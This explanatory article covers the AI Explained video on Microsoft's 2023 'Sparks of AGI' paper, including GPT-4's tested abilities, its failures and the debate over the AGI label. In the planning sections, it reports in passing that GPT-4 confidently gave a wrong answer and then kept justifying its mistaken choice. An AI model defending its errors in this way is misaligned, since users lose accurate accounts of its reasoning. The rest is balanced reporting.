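# AI Explained's 2023 video on Microsoft's "Sparks of AGI" paper about GPT-4

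## GPT-4, the Microsoft paper and the AI Explained channel in March 2023

*'Sparks of AGI' - Bombshell GPT-4 Paper: Fully Read w/ 15 Revelations* is a video that the YouTube channel AI Explained published on 23 March 2023. It covers a 154-page paper that 14 Microsoft researchers had released the day before. They had tested GPT-4, an AI model from the San Francisco company OpenAI, while OpenAI was still developing it. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Bubeck, Chandrasekaran et al., 2023) proposed that this model could reasonably count as an early, incomplete form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. The presenter wrote in the video's description that the paper would "echo around the world" and that he had read all of it in one sitting.

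OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public on 14 March. Kahn (2023) reported in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe...’* that OpenAI described it as much more capable than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, which powered the consumer version of ChatGPT. The Sparks paper came out on 22 March. Its lead author, Sébastien Bubeck, gave a talk on it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology the same day, according to *Essays & Articles*, a page on the design researcher Don Norman's website. Microsoft Research released *AI Frontiers* (2023), a podcast interview with Bubeck, on 23 March, the day of the video.

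### Large language models and general intelligence

GPT-4 is a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. During training, the network predicts the next word in a text, and the training procedure adjusts the values to make the correct word more likely. To write something new, the model predicts a word, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text.

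Bubeck told Microsoft Research that this way of writing was a serious limit. The model could not fully plan its text before it started, and any mistake it made became part of the text it continued from. But he also thought that training on next-word prediction had produced something nobody outside OpenAI expected. He hypothesized that the training text was so large and varied that the system had to "become intelligent" to make sense of it.

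Bubeck supported this with a small experiment from his own group. It trained one network on systems of equations with three variables, and another on the same equations plus Wikipedia. The first could solve only three-variable systems, while the second could also solve systems with four or five variables, despite its much less focused training. Bubeck argued that varied data forces a network to find more general principles. The result is evidence that varied training can help a network go beyond its examples, but it doesn't establish that GPT-4 is intelligent. Bubeck expected researchers to need years, perhaps decades, to find out whether his hypothesis was correct.

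The meaning of AGI was also unsettled. In a May 2023 New York Times article, which the Khaleej Times reprinted as *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, Cade Metz defined it as a machine that can do anything the human brain can do. AIwire's *Has GPT-4 Ignited the Fuse of Artificial General Intelligence?* described it as software that can learn any task or subject, but called the definition "sometimes murky". The Centre for Future Generations, in *Beyond the AI Hype*, listed several proposed thresholds for AI that transforms society, including an economic one from Microsoft of $100 billion in profit.

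Bubeck's interviewer, Ashley Llorens, distinguished between "lowercase" and "uppercase" AGI, and Bubeck accepted the distinction. He said GPT-4 was general intelligence in the lowercase sense because it could discuss and reason about almost any topic, use tools and interact with people. He said it fell short of the uppercase sense because it lacked memory from one session to the next and could not easily learn new concepts. He thought it would qualify if it had both abilities, though he expected others to also require a body and experience of the physical world. He rejected the idea that a general intelligence must cope with every environment or act optimally, since people do neither. Someone using Metz's definition could therefore agree with Bubeck about everything GPT-4 did and still disagree about whether to call it AGI in the lowercase sense.

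### Who wrote the paper, and with what access

Bubeck led the Machine Learning Foundations group at Microsoft Research. His co-authors included Peter Lee, who headed research at the company. Microsoft was OpenAI's main backer. It had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 (O'Brien, 2023, *Microsoft announces major investment in artificial intelligence startup OpenAI*) and had invested again in 2021. On 23 January 2023, two months before the paper, OpenAI (2023) announced a further "multi-year, multi-billion dollar investment" from Microsoft.

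Microsoft would not disclose how much it was investing or what share of OpenAI it would own. GeekWire's *Microsoft’s new multibillion-dollar OpenAI investment comes with new level of secrecy* cited a Bloomberg report of $10 billion. Anonymous sources had told the news site Semafor that Microsoft would take 75% of OpenAI's revenue until it recovered its investment and would then own 49% of the company, according to *Microsoft boosts its investment in OpenAI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. By May, Metz put Microsoft's total investment at $13 billion. The paper's authors were assessing a product in which their employer had a very large stake, as critics soon pointed out.

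The team also got access to GPT-4 through that relationship, while Microsoft was building the model into its Bing search engine. They had it for six months, according to AIwire; Metz wrote of "several months". Their version handled only text, and OpenAI had not yet fine-tuned it (trained it further) to avoid hate speech, misinformation and other unwanted output. Microsoft stated that the public version was less powerful. Outside researchers could try the paper's questions on the public version, but they could not repeat the tests on the team's version.

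### How the authors tested GPT-4

Researchers normally measure AI models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Bubeck gave Microsoft Research several reasons not to use them.

One problem was contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. OpenAI had not revealed what text it used, so the Microsoft team could not know which tests GPT-4 had been trained on. Bubeck's example was BIG-bench, a collection of tests from Google. Its creators had put a hidden code in the files so that they could detect whether a model had been trained on them. GPT-4 could reproduce the code, and Bubeck concluded that it had "seen all of Big Bench". That goes somewhat further than the evidence, which shows that some text containing the code was in the training data, but not how many of the questions were. Even so, it was enough reason to distrust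 a BIG-bench score.

He also thought existing benchmarks were too easy for GPT-4 and human exams were misleading. A software engineering interview does not test whether the candidate will remember today's work tomorrow, because every human candidate will. GPT-4 would not, so its success in mock interviews was weaker evidence that it could do the job than the same result would be for a person. Open-ended work may also have no correct answer to compare with. A model's film review that differs from the one in the answer key could be worse or better.

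The team instead invented difficult, creative tasks whose answers were unlikely to be online, such as drawing a unicorn in a programming language meant for technical diagrams, and judged the results themselves. This reduces the risk of contamination, but readers have to trust the team's choice of tasks and grading. The team acknowledged in the introduction that the approach was subjective and informal. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Microsoft Research Paper Claims Sparks of Artificial Intelligence in GPT-4*, thought the method amounted largely to "look at all these tasks GPT-4 did well on", and read the paper more as an argument for a conclusion than as an open exploration.

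### The 1994 definition of intelligence

"Sparks of AGI" used a definition from psychology to organise its tasks. In *Mainstream Science on Intelligence*, Gottfredson (1994) described intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that includes the ability to reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly, understand complex ideas, and learn quickly and from experience.

The statement goes on to exclude "book learning" and "test-taking smarts", which fits Bubeck's doubts about examination scores.

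Linda Gottfredson, a professor at the University of Delaware, wrote the statement for the Wall Street Journal during the controversy over *The Bell Curve*, a book about intelligence and its social effects. She invited 131 academics to sign it, and 52 of the 100 who replied in time did. Most of its 25 points concern IQ testing and differences between individuals and racial groups. Its suggestion that genes might help explain the racial differences has since been widely rejected. "Sparks of AGI" used only its definition of intelligence, though this too drew objections.

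In the passages that Mowshowitz quoted, "Sparks of AGI" used coding and mathematics to test the listed abilities of reasoning and abstract thought. It used games and outside tools, such as a search engine or a calculator, to test planning, problem solving and, "to some extent", learning. Further experiments tested GPT-4's understanding of people, and a separate section examined its failures of planning. Learning from experience was the hardest item to satisfy because the model kept nothing from one session to the next. The definition also didn't state how much of each ability a system needs, so the researchers had to decide for themselves when GPT-4 had shown enough.

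### What the authors claimed

"Sparks of AGI" became famous for a sentence in its abstract, which says that, given the breadth and depth of GPT-4's abilities, the model could reasonably be viewed as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system. This is worded as an interpretation that others may not share, and "early" and "incomplete" mean that important parts were missing. The claim also covered only the version of GPT-4 tested for the paper.

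"Sparks of AGI" claims in its abstract that GPT-4 can solve new and difficult problems in mathematics, coding, vision, medicine, law and psychology without special prompting, and that its performance on all of these tasks is "strikingly close to human-level". It places GPT-4 in a new group of models, along with ChatGPT and Google's PaLM, that are more general than earlier AI. It also says that fuller versions of AGI may need a new approach that goes beyond next-word prediction.

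The title leaves out most of these qualifications. Bubeck and Lee told Metz that they were unsure how to describe the system's behaviour and chose "Sparks of AGI" because they expected the phrase to appeal to other researchers' imagination.

### The AI Explained channel

The creator and presenter of AI Explained is known publicly as Philip L. According to Big Think's profile *Philip L*, he also writes a newsletter, *Signal to Noise*, and runs AI Insiders, a community of more than 1,000 people who work in generative AI. In *AI Explained Official Podcast*, Philip promises "hype-free" coverage, although the titles of his March 2023 videos include the words "crazy" and "bombshell".

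The channel was still fairly small when GPT-4 came out. In a Twitter post of 15 March 2023, Andreas Klinger put its subscriber count at 19,400 and recommended its summary of OpenAI's technical report on the model. The channel had published that summary, *GPT 4: Full Breakdown* (2023), on the day of the release. Philip wrote that he had read the entire report, "not just the promotional hype", and had gathered 14 details that viewers, or at least the media, might miss. His description of the video linked to the report and several other papers. The Sparks video followed the same plan, with a full reading of the paper and 15 numbered findings.

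A second video on the report, *GPT 4: 9 Revelations*, appeared about a week before the Sparks video. In it, Philip complained that the press was covering Microsoft's $10 billion investment and GPT-4's poems while neglecting the report. He cited page 57 for OpenAI's worry that competition between developers could lower safety standards and speed up AI timelines. He contrasted this with a leaked conversation about pressure from Microsoft's leaders to get the newest models to customers "at very high speed". He also learned from the appendices that OpenAI had consulted "superforecasters", people with a proven record of prediction, and that one of their suggestions for reducing this acceleration was to delay GPT-4 by a further six months.

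A footnote led Philip to the definition of AGI. OpenAI defined AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". It had pledged to stop competing with another company's project and start assisting it if that project had a better-than-even chance of reaching AGI within two years. Philip reasoned that OpenAI must either believe AGI was more than two years away or already be helping a rival, which he thought everyone would have heard about. Otherwise, he reasoned, the definition was so vague that the pledge committed OpenAI to very little.

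OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 95.3% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense in which the model chooses the most likely continuation of a situation. Philip also looked up the paper that introduced the test and took the human score from it, 95.6% or 95.7%. He called the near-tie "a milestone for humanity". His check was careful, but Bubeck distrusted this kind of evidence because the questions in a published benchmark may have been in the training data.

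On the economy, Philip said he had read each study the report linked to. In one experiment, professionals who used ChatGPT finished writing tasks in almost half the time, and experienced assessors who did not know who had used it rated their work higher. In another, programmers with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot finished 56% faster than a control group. Philip then reasoned more loosely that if GPT-4 can do half of your job, you can get twice as much done, and if it can do 90%, ten times as much. At 100%, he said, "there might come a slight problem". In general, a worker's output grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*), where *f* is the share of the job that the model does. The formula assumes that the model's share takes no time and needs no checking, and it has no value when *f* reaches 1.

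The most speculative part of the video was about GPT-5, the expected next model. OpenAI had finished GPT-4 by August 2022, then spent months on safety research and risk assessment before releasing it. Philip thought the same could be happening again. He considered it "pretty clear" that OpenAI was training GPT-5 on Nvidia's new H100 chips, and cited an estimate that 8,000 of them could train a model with 400 billion parameters (the adjustable values) in 20 hours, compared with seven days on the previous generation. He concluded that GPT-5 "may already be done", with months of safety work still to come, possibly a year or more. The chip figures show only that such a run could be quick, and he cited no statement from OpenAI that one had taken place. He referred viewers to one of his earlier videos for more.

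## What the video presented, and what the experiments showed

In the description of *'Sparks of AGI'*, Philip wrote that he had read "all 154 papers", a slip for 154 pages. The title and the opening of the description introduce the paper but don't list his 15 revelations, so they don't show which experiments he chose or what he thought of each one.

Philip gave his earlier video on OpenAI's GPT-4 report an excited title, but still criticised the source. In the video's description, which appears on the recommendation site Upcarta under *GPT 4 Full Breakdown*, he promised "training secrets" and "truly astounding safety checks", but also a "cherry-picked bar exam stat".

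The notes for a May 2023 podcast reportedly call the Sparks video "endorsed by author". The phrase does not identify which of the 14 authors approved of the video, or which parts, so it is weak evidence that the team agreed with Philip's account.

Mowshowitz read the same paper and was much less excited than Philip. He thought most of it was a standard tour of things a GPT model might plausibly do, and he found little new information apart from tool use. The paper barely changed his view. He thought it would be more useful to people who followed the field less closely, which may explain part of the difference, since Philip was presenting it to a general audience on YouTube. Philip's tone was closer to that of Bubeck and colleagues, who described the new models as "challenging our understanding of learning and cognition".

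### Drawing, music and mixed tasks

The team started with mathematical puzzles and the analysis of poetry. Bubeck told Microsoft Research that good answers left him in doubt, because GPT-4's training data might have included something similar from the internet. His three-year-old daughter loves unicorns, and one night he asked GPT-4 to draw one in TikZ, a language that produces diagrams from code. A TikZ program consists of instructions such as "draw an ellipse of this size at this position", so GPT-4 had to work out where each part of the animal belonged without seeing the result. The drawing was abstract and imperfect, but it was recognisably a unicorn, and it changed his mind.

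Bubeck was confident that nobody had put a TikZ unicorn online, and said further experiments confirmed that GPT-4 had drawn its unicorn by itself. He concluded that the model really understood what a unicorn is. The drawing shows that GPT-4 could turn knowledge from text into a spatial arrangement. It is weaker evidence of understanding in general, because the training text presumably included many descriptions of unicorns and plenty of TikZ code for other shapes, and because Bubeck judged the result by eye.

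The team also tried stranger requests, to make copying less likely. *Paper Review* (Sharick, 2023), a slide presentation from Temple University, describes one in which GPT-4 had to build a human figure out of the letters Y, O and H. GPT-4 was less impressive in music. It could write valid tunes in ABC notation, which represents notes as letters, and explain their structure to some extent, but it could produce only the simplest harmony. According to Velez, in *An Overview of Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, it also failed to reproduce or identify the most popular tunes available in that notation.

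Other tasks combined subjects that rarely go together. GPT-4 wrote code that generates random images in the style of the painter Kandinsky. It wrote a letter from Gandhi to his wife supporting Electron, the subatomic particle, for president of the United States. It also proved in verse that there are infinitely many prime numbers.

Mowshowitz did not see why the proof impressed anyone. The usual argument goes back to Euclid. If you multiply together any finite list of primes and add one, the result leaves a remainder of one when divided by any prime on the list, so it must have a prime factor that isn't on the list. The training text would have contained this argument many times, so GPT-4 only had to make it rhyme. Mowshowitz suggested that getting GPT-4 to write a poem that doesn't rhyme would be harder.

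### Coding and mathematics

GPT-4 easily passed mock interviews for software engineering jobs at Amazon, Google and Meta. It outscored every human user of the host website on the Amazon interview. To reduce the risk of testing GPT-4 on problems it had seen in training, the team then collected 100 problems from LeetCode, a site where programmers practise interview questions. All were published after 8 October 2022, when GPT-4's pretraining, the main stage of its training on text, was over. The team reported that GPT-4 performed at about human level or above.

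The LeetCode test is better evidence than the mock interviews, because the LeetCode pages could not have been in the pretraining text. However, some LeetCode problems begin as interview questions that users post on discussion boards, so the pretraining text could still have included nearly identical versions.

Bubeck told Microsoft Research that GPT-4 was "absolutely superhuman at coding". According to Sharick, the paper more modestly judged that GPT-4 compared favourably with the average software engineer at writing focused programs that depend only on public libraries (collections of ready-made code). GPT-4 sometimes wrote invalid code, misunderstood the instructions or produced a program that did something else. Much of a software engineer's work involves large private codebases, and a score on short, self-contained problems is little evidence of skill at that work.

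GPT-4's mathematics was even more uneven. One problem required finding an expression for the yearly change in a population, using it to relate each year's population to the last, and solving the resulting pair of equations. GPT-4 reached the answer with a mostly sound argument, while ChatGPT failed at every stage in several attempts. But GPT-4 also made elementary mistakes and could not do mathematical research. When the researchers pointed out errors and asked it to continue, it often contradicted itself and became less coherent as the conversation went on. The team concluded that it was good at choosing an approach, unreliable at routine calculation and poor at checking its own steps.

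Marking the answers was difficult too. In one proof that the team labelled correct, GPT-4 was working with a function *g*. It had established that *g*(*x*) > *x*² and that *g*(*x*) + *g*(*y*) ≤ 2*xy*, and it needed to show that *g*(*y*) < *y*². The argument is short:

- Suppose instead that *g*(*y*) ≥ *y*². Then *g*(*x*) + *g*(*y*) > *x*² + *y*².
- Since (*x* − *y*)² is never negative, *x*² + *y*² ≥ 2*xy*.
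- So *g*(*x*) + *g*(*y*) > 2*xy*, which contradicts what GPT-4 had already established.

GPT-4 left out the middle step of the proof. A reader of Mowshowitz's review called the proof wrong, then changed this to "incomplete" after other readers filled the gap. If a person had written the proof, a marker might assume they knew the missing step. It is harder to know whether to assume the same of GPT-4.

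### Using tools

The tool experiments gave GPT-4 a way around some of its weaknesses. The researchers told it in the prompt, the text a user gives the model, that it could call certain functions. SEARCH searched the web, CALC did calculations, and CHARACTER returned the letter at a given position in a word. When GPT-4 wrote a call to one of these functions, it received the result as text and continued from there. Search helped with events after its training, the calculator with arithmetic, and the letter function with picking out single letters, which is hard for language models because they process text in chunks that are often whole words.

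GPT-4 had no special training in using tools, but it could choose suitable functions, call several of them in the right order and use the results. In other tests it used tools to send emails, manage a calendar and make reservations.

Mowshowitz found this interesting but thought the prompts were leading, since a model that predicts likely text will probably use a search function if the prompt has just offered it one. He wanted a test that pointed less directly to the tools. The paper's findings partly support him, because GPT-4 used outside tools only when the prompt allowed or called for it. It was also poor at judging when it needed them. Velez reports that when the team asked for the capital of France, GPT-4 searched the web, though it should have been able to answer without searching.

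GPT-4 had more trouble with unusual functions. The team gave it one that read characters in reverse and another that joined pieces of text in reverse. GPT-4 called both as if they were the ordinary versions, and in one case it reported the reversal as an error. With some help, it corrected its mistakes. Bubeck told Microsoft Research that a user could invent a new set of functions, describe them in plain language and have GPT-4 use them to solve a problem. The results with the reversed functions suggest this worked best when the new functions behaved like familiar ones.

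The team also tested whether GPT-4 could act in an environment through text. GPT-4 explored a text-based game, in which the player types commands to move between rooms, and then drew an accurate map. When one of the researchers had a kitchen leak, GPT-4 suggested how to find and fix the cause, and the researcher carried out the steps and reported what they saw. The team acknowledged that it had tried very few real-world problems and could not draw confident conclusions from them.

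### Understanding other people

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or know. Psychologists often test it with short stories. In a typical story, one character puts an object somewhere and leaves the room, and a second character moves it. The psychologist then asks where the first character will look for it on returning. To answer correctly, a person has to separate what the character believes from what is true.

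The Microsoft team tested GPT-4 on scenarios ranging from basic ones to difficult, realistic social situations, and concluded that it had a very advanced theory of mind. GPT-4 was better than earlier models at following several people at once and working out how an action would affect each person's state of mind, especially in the realistic scenarios. These scenarios matter more than the basic ones, which are classic stories that GPT-4 may have seen in training, since they and their answers appear in many psychology texts. The team admitted that its tests were not comprehensive and did not, for example, cover gestures and other non-verbal cues.

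Bubeck went further in his interview, saying that a recent paper had put ChatGPT at roughly the level of a seven-year-old but that he could not really distinguish GPT-4 from an adult. He also described an argument with his wife in which he didn't understand what she wanted from him. He explained the situation to GPT-4 and found its advice detailed and thoughtful. This is a sincere report of good advice, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4 understood his wife or gave advice that suits many arguments between couples.

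Mowshowitz was more impressed here than elsewhere. In one experiment, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had to suggest ways to persuade people to take the Covid-19 vaccine. He thought GPT-4's answer was very good, ChatGPT's was "not bad", and both were better than what the public health authorities had done. This was his own judgement of the text, and nobody measured whether the suggestions would persuade anyone.

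### Why writing out the steps helped with arithmetic

One of the paper's clearest results concerns a calculation that any pocket calculator can do:

116 × 114 + 178 × 157 = ?

GPT-4 was unreliable at problems like this if it answered immediately. It did much better if the prompt told it to think step by step and write down all the intermediate steps before giving the solution. A full working might look like this:

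- 116 × 114 = 11,600 + 1,624 = 13,224
- 178 × 157 = 17,800 + 10,146 = 27,946
- 13,224 + 27,946 = 41,170

The reason lies in how a language model writes. The pieces it predicts are tokens, which are words or parts of words. If *x* is the question and *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on are the tokens of the reply, the model chooses token number *n* using the probability

P(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁),

which depends on the question and on everything the model has written so far. The amount of computation that goes into each token is roughly fixed. To answer immediately, GPT-4 has to produce the first digits of 41,170 before it has written down either product, so it must do the whole calculation internally in very little computation. If it writes the steps, each token requires only a small piece of work. Once 13,224 is on the page, GPT-4 can read it back when it comes to the final addition.

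The team reported that when GPT-4 wrote out the steps, its accuracy was 100% for numbers between 1 and 40 and 90% for numbers between 1 and 200. Larger numbers generally need more steps, and each step is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose that a calculation takes eight steps and GPT-4 gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. It gets the whole calculation right with probability *p*⁸. For this to be 90%, *p* has to be about 98.7%, so an error rate of about 1.3% per step is enough to make one answer in ten wrong.

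GPT-4 also tended to leave out steps. Bubeck saw this as a form of hallucination (a model's invention of false information) because GPT-4 in effect invented the idea that the step was unnecessary. He also gave a more ordinary example, in which the team asked where to find the McDonald's at Seattle's airport and GPT-4 answered gate C2 instead of B3. A second copy of GPT-4 could often catch an invented detail in a summary by comparing the summary with the original text. Bubeck said that nobody yet knew how to fix errors like the airport one, where the prompt contains nothing to check the answer against.

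The researchers described the underlying problem as the lack of an inner dialogue. In another of their examples, they asked GPT-4 how many prime numbers there are between 150 and 250. The answer is 18. A person would list the primes before counting them, on paper or in their head, but GPT-4 could only list them in its answer.

### Failures of planning

Some problems are harder to break into steps. In his talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Bubeck showed GPT-4 failing to change one number on the left of 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 = 92 so that the total became 106, an example the writer Cal Newport describes in *ChatGPT Can't Plan. This Matters*. The total has to rise by 14. Raising the 4 by one adds 7, so the answer is to change the 4 to a 6. Raising the 7 by one adds 4 and raising either 8 by one adds 8, but 14 is not a multiple of 4 or 8, so no other whole-number change works.

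A person finds the answer by trying the options before responding. GPT-4 confidently gave a wrong answer. Bubeck described the same behaviour with a similar equation in his interview with Microsoft Research. GPT-4 chose a digit more or less at random, and when that digit failed, it kept making mistakes to justify the choice.

The team distinguished between incremental tasks, which a writer can complete one word or sentence at a time, and discontinuous tasks, which need a sudden insight before any progress is possible. It argued that step-by-step instructions do not always help with discontinuous tasks. The equation is a doubtful example of a discontinuous task, because a model could work incrementally by writing out the effect of changing each of the four numbers and then choosing. GPT-4's failure shows that it did not do this unprompted.

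Mowshowitz therefore suggested a narrower description, that GPT-4 could plan only in steps it wrote into its context window (the text it can see as it works). He added that needing a user to lead it carefully through a plan is the opposite of being able to plan.

Newport argued more broadly in 2024 that these tasks require a system to simulate the future, and that language models of any size will never be able to do so, because information passes through the network in one direction with no way to go back and explore alternatives. A reader replied beneath the article that this applies only while the model produces a single token. Each token becomes part of the input for the next one, so a model can write a plan and then follow it. The arithmetic results support the reader, since GPT-4 did better when it could use its own earlier text. They do not show that reusing its own text is enough for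 every kind of planning, but failures by one model could not prove that planning is impossible for all future ones.

In the last example, GPT-4 had to write a poem that made sense and whose last line was its first line in reverse. It began with "I heard his voice across the crowd" and so had to end with "Crowd the across voice his heard I". A writer who thinks ahead would choose an opening that works in both directions, such as "Night follows day". The researchers took the result as evidence that GPT-4 could keep neighbouring parts of a text consistent but could not plan the text as a whole.

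Mowshowitz suspected that GPT-4 was instead confused by the instructions, as it had been by the reversed functions. He tried to get GPT-4 to devise a poetry assignment that would test its own planning. On the second attempt it seemed to understand what he wanted, but it proposed that each line be longer than the one before, a rule that a poet can follow one line at a time without planning ahead.

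## The dispute over calling GPT-4 an early AGI

Bubeck and colleagues reported these planning failures and still described GPT-4 as an early AGI. Critics attacked the label within weeks. The dispute mixed up three largely independent questions: what GPT-4 could do, what counts as AGI, and how much evidence a scientific paper should give. A reader could accept every result in the paper but reject the label because they use a stricter definition of AGI, or think that GPT-4 deserved the label but that the paper had not shown it.

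### The authors' case

"Sparks of AGI" based its case mainly on GPT-4's breadth. Earlier AI systems could beat people at one thing, such as the board game Go, while GPT-4 did well in fields as different as law and coding. Bubeck told Microsoft Research that he regarded all the earlier systems as narrow and had never expected to live to see real artificial intelligence. The paper's abstract adds that GPT-4 needed no special prompting, which matters because a user who has to coach a model through a task deserves some of the credit. This claim is also a weak point in the case, since GPT-4's arithmetic improved greatly when the team told it to write out its steps.

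Bubeck admitted that intelligence is very hard to define, though "we recognize it when we see it". He compared GPT-4 with a search engine, which can also answer difficult questions but isn't called intelligent. He thought GPT-4 was different because it could explain, review and discuss its answers. However, a fluent explanation is weak evidence of understanding. Bubeck himself reported that when GPT-4 chose the wrong digit in an arithmetic puzzle, it then justified the mistake.

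He also argued that GPT-4 had a different kind of intelligence from a person's, since it could solve Olympiad-level mathematics problems and then make an elementary school mistake in addition. This argument makes the claim harder to refute, because GPT-4's failures, including silly errors, no longer count against it in the way that a person's would. Bubeck did say that discovering new knowledge, such as a proof of a theorem that no human knows how to prove, would leave "no ambiguity". GPT-4 could not do this, and he was not certain that later models would. He imagined GPT-5 proving the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, with a proof that a computer could verify but no person could understand.

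The authors defend calling GPT-4 an early AGI partly by being open about its limits. Besides the missing memory and learning, Bubeck said that GPT-4 still hallucinated a lot and that people could not yet use it for critical work. He called it an open question whether researchers could fix this or whether it was a "fatal error" in large language models. According to Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2023), the paper also lists trouble with confidence calibration, meaning GPT-4 was bad at judging how likely its answers were to be right. The authors called GPT-4 an "incomplete" AGI because of these limits, but a critic could just as well cite them as reasons not to call it AGI at all.

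### Whether outsiders could test the claim

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of large language models, responded with an essay, *The Sparks of AGI? Or the End of Science?* Freethink's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and claims it has achieved AGI* quotes his objection that the paper's core claim "literally cannot be tested with serious scrutiny", because scientists had no access to the training data.

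The training data matters because when GPT-4 solves a hard problem, it may have worked out the solution or adapted one from its training text. The answer can look the same in both cases, so a researcher would need to search the training text to tell them apart. Bubeck shared this worry but concluded that researchers should invent new tasks, whereas Marcus concluded that nobody outside OpenAI could properly test the claim.

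Marcus's objection is stronger against claims about how GPT-4 produced its answers than against claims about what it could do. People can check that a new program runs without seeing the training data, and the team took a reasonable precaution against simple copying by using programming problems from after the main stage of training. But the claim of general intelligence depends on how GPT-4 produced its answers, because a model that adapted solutions from a very large store would also appear to have broad abilities.

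Outside researchers had only the public version of GPT-4, so access to the training data alone would not have let them verify the paper's results. Any failure to reproduce a result could have been due to differences between that version and the one used in the paper.

The Decoder also described research that looked inside small transformers, the type of neural network behind GPT-4, and found that they learn general internal "circuits" for tasks such as predicting moves in the board game Othello. This suggests that training on prediction can produce more than superficial statistics. It was still unclear whether the same was true of large language models, and the Microsoft team called explaining GPT-4's workings "a formidable challenge".

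In Metz's article, which the Khaleej Times reprinted, Carnegie Mellon University researcher Maarten Sap called the paper an example of big companies "co-opting the research paper format into PR pitches". He pointed out that "Sparks of AGI" itself said its approach might not meet the rigorous standards of scientific evaluation. Its authors can reply that early, informal exploration of a new system is useful and that they labelled it as such. That is a fair defence of the experiments but a weaker one of the title, which reached many more people than the introduction did.

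Lack of access to the model also affects AI Explained's video. Philip could read all 154 pages of the paper, but he could not run any of its tests on the early GPT-4, and he published before other researchers had much time to respond. He could still check the references, repeat the paper's caveats and tell viewers who employed its authors. The video's title puts "Sparks of AGI" in quotation marks, attributing the phrase to the paper, while "Bombshell" is Philip's own description.

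### The editorial behind the definition

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), discussed the paper on their podcast on 7 April 2023. The episode, DAIR Institute's *A GPT-4 Fanfiction Novella* (2023), also covered OpenAI's safety document for GPT-4 and an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The show notes list the paper under "hype", include the advice to "check the citations" and link to a 1997 editorial that the paper had cited for its definition of intelligence.

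The editorial is Gottfredson's Wall Street Journal statement on IQ and group differences, which an academic journal reprinted in 1997. Five days after the podcast, Bjarnason (2023), a web developer in Iceland, pointed out the same connection in *Linda Gottfredson*. He linked to a page about Gottfredson by the Southern Poverty Law Center, an American civil rights organisation that tracks extremism. It is unclear whether the authors later revised the passage.

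The researchers have a good reply to objections that are only about the definition's source. The words they borrowed mention neither race nor IQ scores, and they could have taken a similar list of abilities from a psychology textbook without changing any of the experiments. Still, a statement academics signed during a political controversy is a poor authority on what intelligence is, and a reader who follows the reference might reasonably ask why the team chose it.

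Bender objects to more than the choice of source. In a later text, Bender (2026) describes human intelligence as an "ill-defined concept, based on race science" and on the idea that one number can represent a person's cognitive abilities. If she is right, a different citation would not have helped, because the idea of general intelligence is itself flawed. "Sparks of AGI" infers a single general capability from success at many separate tasks, so her objection applies directly to it.

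Bender also argues that AI products only seem to learn flexibly because people mistake a collection of separate, purpose-built systems for a single system. That description fits the early GPT-4 poorly, because the same network wrote the code, the proofs and the verse, and it had a search engine and a calculator only when the team offered them. Her argument against treating intelligence as a single quantity doesn't depend on this point, but it also doesn't explain why one network could do so many different things.

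### What counts as AGI

Some researchers told Metz that general intelligence requires familiarity with the physical world, which GPT-4 had encountered only in text. Bubeck told Microsoft Research that this was a philosophical question, and that he saw no problem with a generally intelligent being that exists only in the digital world. He also doubted that GPT-4's lack of its own goals, beyond producing the next token, ruled out general intelligence.

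Even some enthusiasts disagreed with him about the need for a body. Two days after the paper was published, the AI commentator Alan Thompson raised his "countdown" to AGI from 42% to 48% in the newsletter LifeArchitect's *The Memo* (2023) because of the paper and the release of GPT-4. But he said it could not pass 60% until a model worked in an autonomous robot.

The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, whom Freethink quotes, raised a different objection, that a language model does not notice when its user disappears for a week halfway through a chat. It does nothing until the next prompt arrives, and it has no information about events after its training. Part of this is the lack of memory and learning that Bubeck had already conceded. The rest concerns awareness, and whether that matters depends on the definition of AGI. If AGI means matching people across most cognitive tasks, a system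 could qualify without noticing that time had passed.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI more strictly than Bubeck did, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". GPT-4 was a long way from that in March 2023. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said shortly before the release that "we don't have an actual AGI", as Fanatical Futurist reports. Altman and Bubeck could both be right, since Altman was talking about a system that could replace most human work and Bubeck about one that could discuss almost any subject.

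A year after the paper, Mitchell (2024) wrote in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence* that the AI community was still debating what AGI means, or "whether it means anything coherent at all". She thought the debate mattered outside universities because companies and governments were making important decisions based on what they expected AGI to be.

*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) argues that every definition of AGI contains assumptions about which kinds of intelligence are worth building, and that researchers risk mistaking these political and social choices for technical ones. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) goes further and recommends that the field replace AGI as its main goal with more specific and varied ones. Neither argument shows that Bubeck was wrong about GPT-4, but they suggest that more experiments of the same kind would not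 have settled whether to call it AGI, because the two sides had not agreed on what the experiments needed to show.

### Microsoft's interest and the draft title

Sap's remark about PR also referred to Microsoft's financial stake in OpenAI. The Decoder concluded that the work was good publicity for GPT-4, however intelligent the model really was. Thompson, who admired the paper, also acknowledged its "marketing" angle.

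Microsoft's press office was more cautious than its researchers. A spokesperson told the technology site Motherboard that the company was "not focused on trying to achieve AGI" and was building tools to assist people in their work. PYMNTS's *Microsoft’s ‘General Artificial Intelligence’ Claims Spark Debate* quotes Peter Lee as saying that his initial strong scepticism had turned into frustration, annoyance and "maybe even fear". Lee may well have been sincere, but a sincere researcher can still choose tests that favour the model or mark its answers generously. The conflict of interest is therefore a good reason to want independent tests, though it is not evidence that any particular result was wrong.

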